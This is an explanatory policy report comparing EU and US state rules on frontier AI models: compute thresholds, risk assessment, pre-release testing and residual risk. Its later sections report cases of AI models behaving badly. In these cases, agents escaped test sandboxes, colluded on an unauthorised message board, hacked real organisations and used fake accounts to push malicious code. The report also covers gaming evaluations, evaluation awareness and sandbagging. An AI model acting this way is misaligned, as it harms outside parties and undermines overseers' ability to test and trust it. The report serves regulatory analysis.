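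More efficient training has a similar effect. If a developer could match the 405-billion-parameter model with a fifth of the computation, the new model would need about 7.6 × 10^24 operations and would also fall below 10^25.

Many models can work through a problem at length before answering, and may solve harder problems when they do. Training compute includes the reinforcement learning that teaches them to do this, but not the computation they use for each answer. A user who pays for more of that computation may get better results from the same model, but its legal classification stays the same.

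These objections suggest different remedies. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training gets cheaper. If the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as more developers pass it. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a higher threshold, even though some of the dangers that justify the rules do not diminish when a better model appears. The EU can correct individual cases by designating a model below the threshold or exempting one above it, but the state laws allow neither.

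The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can tell before a large training run whether they will pass it, because they plan and reserve computing capacity in advance. They usually cannot measure a model's dangerous abilities until they have trained it and run demanding tests. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would therefore require developers to test their models to find out whether they had a duty to test them, and it might reward developers for testing less thoroughly.

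Capability thresholds work better at a later stage, after compute has determined which developers must assess their models. The state laws require large frontier developers to define the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to assess whether their models reach them. The results guide the safeguards developers apply. The US federal government's 2026 order on frontier models, by contrast, sets no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

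Revenue is easier to verify than compute or capability because companies already keep accounts, but it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with how dangerous its model is. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledges in the law, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may then require further legislation.

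Any fixed compute threshold will need revising. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can make the change through secondary legislation, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could have reduced the Commission's reliance on compute.

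California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the state's definitions. It must favour tests that developers can apply early and easily and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a compute test early and easily, but outsiders can estimate compute only if the developer publishes the model's size and training data, or the chip-hours it used.

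## What risk assessment must a developer complete before release?

In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test the model, assess the large-scale harm it could cause and reduce that risk, both before and after release. California, New York and Illinois instead require large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to summarise what they found. All four laws use foreseeability to limit which risks a developer must consider. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires developers to address systemic risks, which include "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. The state laws cover only "foreseeable and material" risks.

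### What "reasonably foreseeable" means for a general-purpose model

None of the four laws defines "foreseeable". In ordinary legal usage, a harm is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the same position would have seen it as a real possibility. A developer therefore has no excuse for overlooking a danger that competent developers would have noticed.

A known risk is one that somebody has observed, in this model or a similar one. A conceivable risk is any harm a person can imagine, with or without evidence. Reasonably foreseeable risks include known risks and harms that nobody has observed but that are a real possibility given the evidence.

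Because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, its developer has to start from what the model can do, who will have access to it and what they are likely to connect it to. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, which covers systemic risk, tells developers to consider the software others may foreseeably build the model into and the computing power it will have when it runs. It also lists ways to look for risks, including literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews and studies of competing models. A developer that did none of this research would struggle to argue that a risk described in the published literature was unforeseeable.

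Some risks are hard to classify. Suppose that several hundred companies use the same model to manage their cash, and that a false report about a bank spreads online. Each company's copy of the model treats the report as credible and moves the company's deposits elsewhere, and the bank fails within hours. A developer testing one copy at a time would miss this risk, because moving the deposits looks like a sensible precaution for any single company.

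Developers already know that language models sometimes accept false reports. The copies could conceivably also favour one bank over another for reasons nobody could trace, but a developer need not plan for this without evidence of such a tendency. The bank run is harder to classify, assuming nothing like it has happened yet. The copies share the same weights, so they are likely to react alike, and bank runs by human depositors have a long history. But many companies may require a person to approve large transfers, and the danger depends on how many companies adopt the model. On this evidence, the risk becomes reasonably foreseeable once the developer markets the model for managing cash or learns that many customers use it that way, which might not happen until six months after release.

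New evidence can also change the risk assessment required of a whole industry. Singer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trust but Verify* that several previously hypothetical risks became documented problems in the year after California passed its law. For example, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so no developer can now treat either risk as merely conceivable.

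### The EU process during training

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" from the models' development, release or use. The definition of systemic risk narrows "possible" to something closer to "foreseeable", except for risks that arise from a model's reach alone.

The Code sets out a process for meeting these duties. Developers may rely on it until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

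As an example, a fictional American company called Larkfield, with $2 billion in annual revenue, plans to release a model called Heron on 1 March 2027. It trains Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and twice the states' threshold. Heron is more capable than Larkfield's earlier models. Customers will use it through an API and connect it to their own software. Larkfield has signed the Code.

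| Stage | Date | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|---|
| During training | 1 September 2026 | Notifies the Commission that Heron will pass the threshold |
| | By 29 September 2026 | Approves its safety framework, within four weeks of the notice |
| | By 6 October 2026 | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework, within five business days |
| | September 2026 to January 2027 | Runs quick tests at points set in the framework |
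| Before release | 25 January to 19 February 2027 | Runs full evaluations, with outside evaluators, over 20 business days |
| | Late February 2027 | Estimates the risks, adds and tests safeguards, decides whether to proceed |
| | 1 March 2027 | Sends the Model Report to the AI Office and releases Heron |
| After release | By 22 March 2027 | Sends the full report, if it has used the 15-day extension |
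| | Continuously | Monitors Heron and reports serious incidents |
| | By 1 September 2027 | Updates the Model Report |
| | By 1 March 2028 | Reviews the framework |

The safety framework is Larkfield's general plan for managing systemic risk. It specifies when the company will run quick tests during training, for example each time the computation used so far doubles. It also defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous ability, and the safeguards each tier requires. For hacking, one tier might be finding common flaws in small programs, and the next might be breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do. Larkfield must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

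Heron's developers then identify its systemic risks. The European Commission names four that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it easier to build or use these weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
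- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Larkfield must also look for other risks, using a list of examples that includes major accidents, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and economic security. The bank run comes under economic security, so Larkfield must consider it but may conclude that the risk is not systemic. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The danger probably does depend on advanced abilities, because companies are unlikely to let a weak model move their money, though Larkfield could argue that a weaker model would believe the same false report.

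For each risk it identifies, Larkfield writes scenarios describing how the harm could come about. These determine what it should test.

### Evaluations, estimates and safeguards before release

The European Commission does not prescribe particular tests. Developers choose methods that suit the risk and are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of the field, beyond accepted best practice. For biological weapons, Larkfield might run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. For hacking, it might have Heron try to break into a copy of a corporate network. Larkfield must also include some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of questions, because a fixed list covers only what its designers thought to look for.

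A model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Developers must therefore try at least as hard to bring out its abilities as the attackers in the scenario could. If criminals could equip Heron with hacking tools and run it for a hundred hours, Larkfield must test it under similar conditions. Larkfield must also use methods that reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, testers should have access to the version of Heron with the fewest safeguards, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone bypassed it.

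Next, Larkfield estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Suppose it puts the chance of a bank run at 1% to 3% a year and the damage at €2 billion to €10 billion. The expected loss is then between €20 million and €300 million a year, a fifteenfold range that itself depends on guesses about how companies will use Heron. The Commission also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", or a grid that rates a harm as unlikely but high-impact. Words avoid false precision, but they make it harder to compare developers' estimates.

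Larkfield uses these estimates to decide whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its framework, allowing a safety margin for error. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess them again before proceeding. It could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, train Heron to refuse certain requests, or block suspicious inputs and outputs. For the bank run, it might give customers a tool that holds large transfers until a person approves them. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to get round them, and Larkfield must test whether they do.

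Developers can also give different customers different levels of access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the American developer Anthropic did this in November 2026 with two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This approach works only while the developer controls access to the model.

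Heron's weights need protection too, because a thief could run the model without Larkfield's filters. Under the Code, a developer must plan for outside attackers at least as capable as a group of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. The Code also requires protection against insiders, including AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company. These security requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

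### Outside evaluators and the Model Report

Besides running its own tests, Larkfield must have independent evaluators test Heron for each systemic risk and give them adequate access, information and time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. Evaluators count as independent only if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. They also need expertise in both the risk and model testing.

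There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for a particular risk. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. Heron is more capable than its predecessors, so Larkfield cannot use this exception. A smaller, cheaper version released later might qualify.

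The earlier model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but the European Commission also accepts models released before it published the Code in July 2025. A developer could therefore skip outside evaluation by comparing a new model with one that never went through that assessment. The developer must still know enough about the older model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

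The second exception applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then proceed without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. How often developers can use this exception will depend on the number of qualified evaluators and how much work they can take on.

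Larkfield reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. For Heron, one such condition might be that more than a certain number of companies let it move money without human approval. The report also contains the results of every relevant evaluation, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. The samples let the AI Office see how the model behaved and judge whether the developer has interpreted the scores correctly.

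The report is due by release, but the European Commission allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. Larkfield would then have to send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any information about major changes in the risks. It could submit the detailed test results as late as three weeks after customers started using Heron.

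Even when a developer submits its report on time, the AI Office has no time to study it before release, and the developer does not need the Office's approval. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to request access to a model for its own evaluations, require safeguards or have a model withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical discussions, which may already be under way when a report arrives.

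After release, Larkfield monitors how people use Heron and gives independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Larkfield must not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules. If new evidence materially undermines its reasons for releasing Heron, Larkfield must update the report within a reasonable time. If a planned change to Heron would materially undermine those reasons, Larkfield must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change.

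### What the three states require for the same model

Larkfield also counts as a large frontier developer under all three state laws. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it must publish a framework on its website and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company defines dangerous levels of ability, tests whether a model has reached them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews all this before deciding to release a model. Larkfield must review the framework every year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

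*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* lists the same ten topics, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them, while California requires a description of how they "approach" them. A framework that states only general intentions is less likely to satisfy New York's wording, though neither state specifies how much detail is enough.

Larkfield must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases Heron. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also summarise Larkfield's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took under its framework. Larkfield can give outside testers early access before publishing the report, because the states do not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment.

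Illinois requires the same summaries, in a machine-readable format. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* lists the transparency reports among the duties that start in 2028, but the Act sets that date only for the framework and the audits. The reports appear to be due from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. For a year, a large developer would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause Larkfield little difficulty, because it needs a framework for California anyway.

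The states cover fewer risks than the EU does. The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes from catastrophic risk any information that the public can already find in much the same form. A passage that Heron merely repeats from a chemistry textbook does not count, but an explanation of why somebody's attempt to make a nerve agent failed may. Larkfield cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's model would give the same help, because the public source must be something other than a foundation model.

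The bank run would probably fall outside all three state laws, however foreseeable it became. The damage might exceed $1 billion, but the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or crime, or escaped anyone's control. Illinois also doesn't count falls in the value of shares as property damage.

California and Illinois also require reporting on models that a developer uses internally. Larkfield must send each state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. This matters for a company that uses its newest model for its own research long before selling it.

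No state requires Heron to pass a set test or reach a minimum score, whereas China has a test standard for services that go through its filing system. The states also do not require outside evaluators to test a model. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using them, and its report must state what role they played, if any. The developer does not need a state agency to approve the results and does not have to give an agency the underlying data. An analysis for the California Assembly called the state's law "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

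Singer and colleagues describe the idea behind it as "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own methods, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. Once a large developer publishes a framework, it must follow it and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. This makes specific promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to keep them vague. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

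### What developers now test and report

A system card is a developer's public report on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. All three states accept a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier pair of products built on one model. Anthropic tested the model under its own Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework.

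Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. Both the EU and the states expect this sequence of a threshold, a test against it and a safeguard that depends on the result.

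Anthropic also judged the model much less capable than the company's own researchers and engineers, and rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It found the model more capable at hacking overall than any other it had released, and it kept filters on Fable 5.1 that it expected to block some harmless requests. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A reader cannot tell from these labels whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold, and neither the EU nor the states require developers to give a number.

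The next card, for the 5.2 models, covers a similar range of topics. The contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes biological threats, autonomy, alignment, cyber abilities and malicious influence campaigns. These roughly match the four risks the European Commission names.

That card also includes an outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) used API access and some information from Anthropic to study how far Mythos 5.2 could speed up or automate AI research. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research.

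METR did the work under an unpaid agreement, which supports its independence. It drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text. METR's observations concern an early version of the model and date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release on 9 November. A state transparency report only has to give the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The European Commission also requires developers to describe the access and resources the evaluators had, which helps readers judge how much weight to give the findings.

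Developers can change the thresholds they test against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A change may correct a poorly chosen threshold, or it may let a developer avoid a safeguard that the old threshold would have required. California's rule on publishing reasons within 30 days lets outsiders examine a change after it happens, but it does not require anyone's consent.

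### How the regimes compare

| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Four named systemic risks, plus others the developer identifies | Catastrophic risks | Same as California | Same as California |
| Choice of tests | Developer chooses, within the Code's standards for rigour | Developer chooses | Developer chooses, and describes its approach in detail | Developer chooses |
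| Probability and severity | Developer must estimate both | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Optional; developer reports their role | Optional; developer reports their role | Optional; developer reports their role, and has a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Who sees the results | AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in machine-readable summary |
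| Report due | By release, or up to 15 business days later | By release | By release | By release |

A company in Larkfield's position can do most of this work once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template for developers, draws mainly on the EU's Code, and a similar framework would cover much of what the states ask for. But a developer that did only what California requires could still fall short of the Code because it lacked an outside evaluation, an estimate of severity or any assessment of harmful manipulation.

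The public may nevertheless learn more under the state laws than under the European rules. In Europe, developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The states require publication by large developers for every new frontier model, but also allow redactions for trade secrets and security.

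## How much can tests before release show?

Testing a model before release can prove that it has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a copy of a company network, the developer knows it has that ability. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testers who find no risks have not shown that the risks are low. Other safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but nobody can yet show that a language model meets such a target.

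Chance explains part of the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its runs. The probability that n independent runs show nothing wrong is:

(1 − p)^n

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. It did so in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, testers who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the fault appeared only once in 1,000 runs, testers would have had a 4% chance of seeing it in 43 runs and would have needed about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. Yet a model that handled ten million similar tasks a day would show the fault about 10,000 times daily.

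This calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Often they don't, and more runs cannot correct for that.

### Why tests can understate a model's abilities

Testers always measure a model together with the instructions and tools they give it. Anthropic asked teams of specialists to work on difficult scientific scenarios with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages from the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. But the teams had significant trouble with the software around the model, and the published scores do not show how much better the teams would have done if it had worked well.

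Such scores are also hard to turn into a decision. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but objects that Anthropic did not explain what result would have reached it. Readers can therefore see that the models are becoming more useful, but can't tell how close Mythos 5.2 is to the threshold.

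Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, adapts to the model better than a fixed test. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the results vary with who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. Two competent teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

Models also change after the tests. Much of their improvement now comes from work done after initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power for each answer. Customers make changes too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the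 same. If FoloToy had fine-tuned the model in its teddy bear to be friendlier, it might have introduced a fault that OpenAI could not have found before release. Rerunning the same benchmarks might not have revealed it either.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, become less useful as models improve, because a benchmark can't distinguish between models once most of them score close to the maximum. In early 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person just under ten minutes. A year later they could complete tasks that take about half an hour, and models have since gone well beyond that. A set of ten-minute tasks that separated strong models from weak ones in 2025 would be of little use for comparing the models of late 2026. If a model gets a near-perfect score on a test for a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer use that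 test to rule the danger out, and has to build a harder one or assume that the model is dangerous.

Some benchmarks instead overstate ability. Models can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut, without the skill the question is meant to measure. The report also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

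Outside testers can correct some of a developer's mistakes, but they usually have less time and access than the developer. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks, and the US government's voluntary review allows up to 30 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Access can also depend on the developer's goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI for the first time, according to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. METR did test Mythos 5.1, and AISI tested a pre-release version of the next model.

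### The break-ins during testing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were running as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

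The agents worked together to pursue goals that none could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). A developer that tested one agent at a time would have underestimated what the models could do. The same is true of the bank run described earlier.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic found three runs in which its models had entered or interacted with the systems of real organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had run these evaluations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

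According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), one model accessed a production database. Another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

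A developer learns from a test only if a person or a reliable program examines the results. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that it had missed in its first search, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The incident was a break-in from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

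Anthropic initially stressed that it had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own. The models were trying to complete their assigned tasks, and in most cases they wrongly believed that their surroundings were simulated. By September the company judged the behaviour misaligned, or not as intended, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Older models carried on after finding signs that they had reached the open internet, while the newest one stopped, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

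In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) called it a serious incident.

### When the harm comes before release

After the break-ins, Anthropic told the public that developers test a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". That uncertainty also makes testing hazardous. To measure a model's full ability, testers often switch off its safeguards and then ask it to attack something, which leaves the barrier between the test and the outside world as the main protection. AISI concluded that this barrier has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

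Duties that begin at release come too late to prevent such harm. One of the models in Anthropic's four incidents was an internal research model, and another was the early version of Opus 4.6. The states require transparency reports only at release, so a developer doesn't have to publish one for a model it never releases. California and Illinois also require summaries of risks from internal use, but it is unclear whether running a model only to test it counts as internal use.

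EU law imposes duties earlier, during training, but it may not cover a research model that the company never releases at all. The European Commission also gained its power to fine model developers only on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has since questioned both companies, and California has sued OpenAI.

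A law meant to prevent harm during testing would need a different trigger, such as the start of a large training run or the first test of a dangerous ability. It would also need different requirements. Requiring someone to check the internet connection before each evaluation might have kept Anthropic's models offline, but requiring a published risk summary would not have.

### When models suspect a test

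A model that can recognise a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, may behave better during the test than it usually would. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reported this figure from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour, because it may have considered the possibility and then acted as it would have anyway.

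Anthropic uses a stricter measure than AISI, which counted runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. Anthropic's investigators examine the model's internal activity for signs that it treats the situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Because the measures differ, these figures do not conflict with AISI's.

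Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. Its August 2026 risk report also lists the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. But cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of the effect's size or even its direction. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

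The effect probably depends on what the testers want to measure. When they test an ability, the model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". AISI had found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That was in January, before Anthropic released the models involved in the summer's incidents.

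When testers study how a model tends to behave, its awareness of being tested can distort the results in both directions. The model may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, or badly because it thinks that nobody real will be hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the second explanation could excuse Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test, using simulated versions of the original evaluation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

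Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, which would also benefit customers, or from newer models recognising tests more often, in which case it might disappear in ordinary use.

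### What tests still achieve

Testing is still useful, because it has repeatedly found problems that developers then reduced. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways round a model's safety rules. Between two generations of models, the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI tested remained vulnerable, but many fewer people can carry out an attack that takes hours of expert work than one that takes minutes.

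In response to the break-ins, AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic suspended all cyber evaluations that could reach the public internet while it added protections.

Developers can allow for underestimation by adding a safety margin, as the Code requires and as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1's cyber filters. The margin must be larger than the error in the tests. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and so adds safeguards at 40%. That 20-point margin is enough if better tools would raise the model's score by 10 points, but not if they would raise it by 30, because a model that scored 35% in the test could then reach 65% without any added safeguards. Developers rarely know how much better tools would raise the score. Margins also work best when abilities grow gradually, and Anthropic's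 August risk report lists sudden changes as models get larger among the limits of its analysis. Mowshowitz thinks the latest increase in biological ability was probably too small to matter, but doubts that the current method would detect a sudden jump in advance.

Monitoring after release can catch some of what testers miss, including harms that depend on how many people use a model. But AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

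Many developers therefore combine tests, filters and monitoring, an approach known as defence in depth. If each of three layers stops 90% of harmful attempts and they fail independently, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But the layers may share a weakness. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of being observed could look safe both in testing and under monitoring, and more than one attempt in 1,000 would then get through. The developer of an open-weight model has no monitoring layer, so its release decision depends far more on the tests already done.

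## May a model be released when some of its risks cannot be reduced?

Developers may usually release such a model. The AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois allow the release of models with known risks and set no maximum level of risk. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice may not release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but they write the criteria for that judgment themselves. New York's legislature passed a ban in 2025 on releasing models that create an "unreasonable risk", but removed it the following year.

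Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. The European Parliament's 2023 draft used a narrower term, "non-mitigable", for risks that a developer cannot remove. Very few risks are strictly non-mitigable, because a developer can nearly always make the model refuse more requests, offer it to fewer customers or not release it. The term therefore usually describes a risk that the developer can't reduce further while still selling a useful model.

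### Three possible rules

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, has applied all its safeguards. It estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that Heron will help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and thinks the true figure could be three times as high.

If the law requires only disclosure, Larkfield publishes the estimate and releases Heron. If the law allows release only when the residual risk is acceptable, the result depends on the limit Larkfield sets. If that limit is 2 in 1,000, its best estimate is below the limit but its upper estimate is above it, so Larkfield would have to add safeguards or wait if it allowed for its own uncertainty. If the law itself set a limit of 1 in 10,000, Larkfield could not release Heron however useful it was.

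Fixed limits work for lead in toys because a laboratory can measure lead. Nobody can measure the chance of an attack that precisely, so legislators have good reason to avoid a number. The main texts instead take these positions:

| Text | May a developer release a model with residual risk? | Who decides how much is too much? |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's 2023 draft | Yes, if it documents and registers the risk | Nobody |
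| EU Code of Practice | Only if the risk is acceptable | The developer, though the AI Office can challenge it |
| New York bill passed in June 2025 | Not if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| California, New York and Illinois laws today | Yes, if it makes the required disclosures and follows its own framework | The developer, through its framework |

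In its 2023 draft, the European Parliament wanted developers to explain why their remaining risks "cannot be mitigated". This wording did not cover a developer that could have reduced a risk but found it too expensive. Such a developer would have had to reduce the risk or claim that reducing it was technically impossible. The draft did not require anyone to accept the explanation before the model's release.

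### What the Code treats as acceptable

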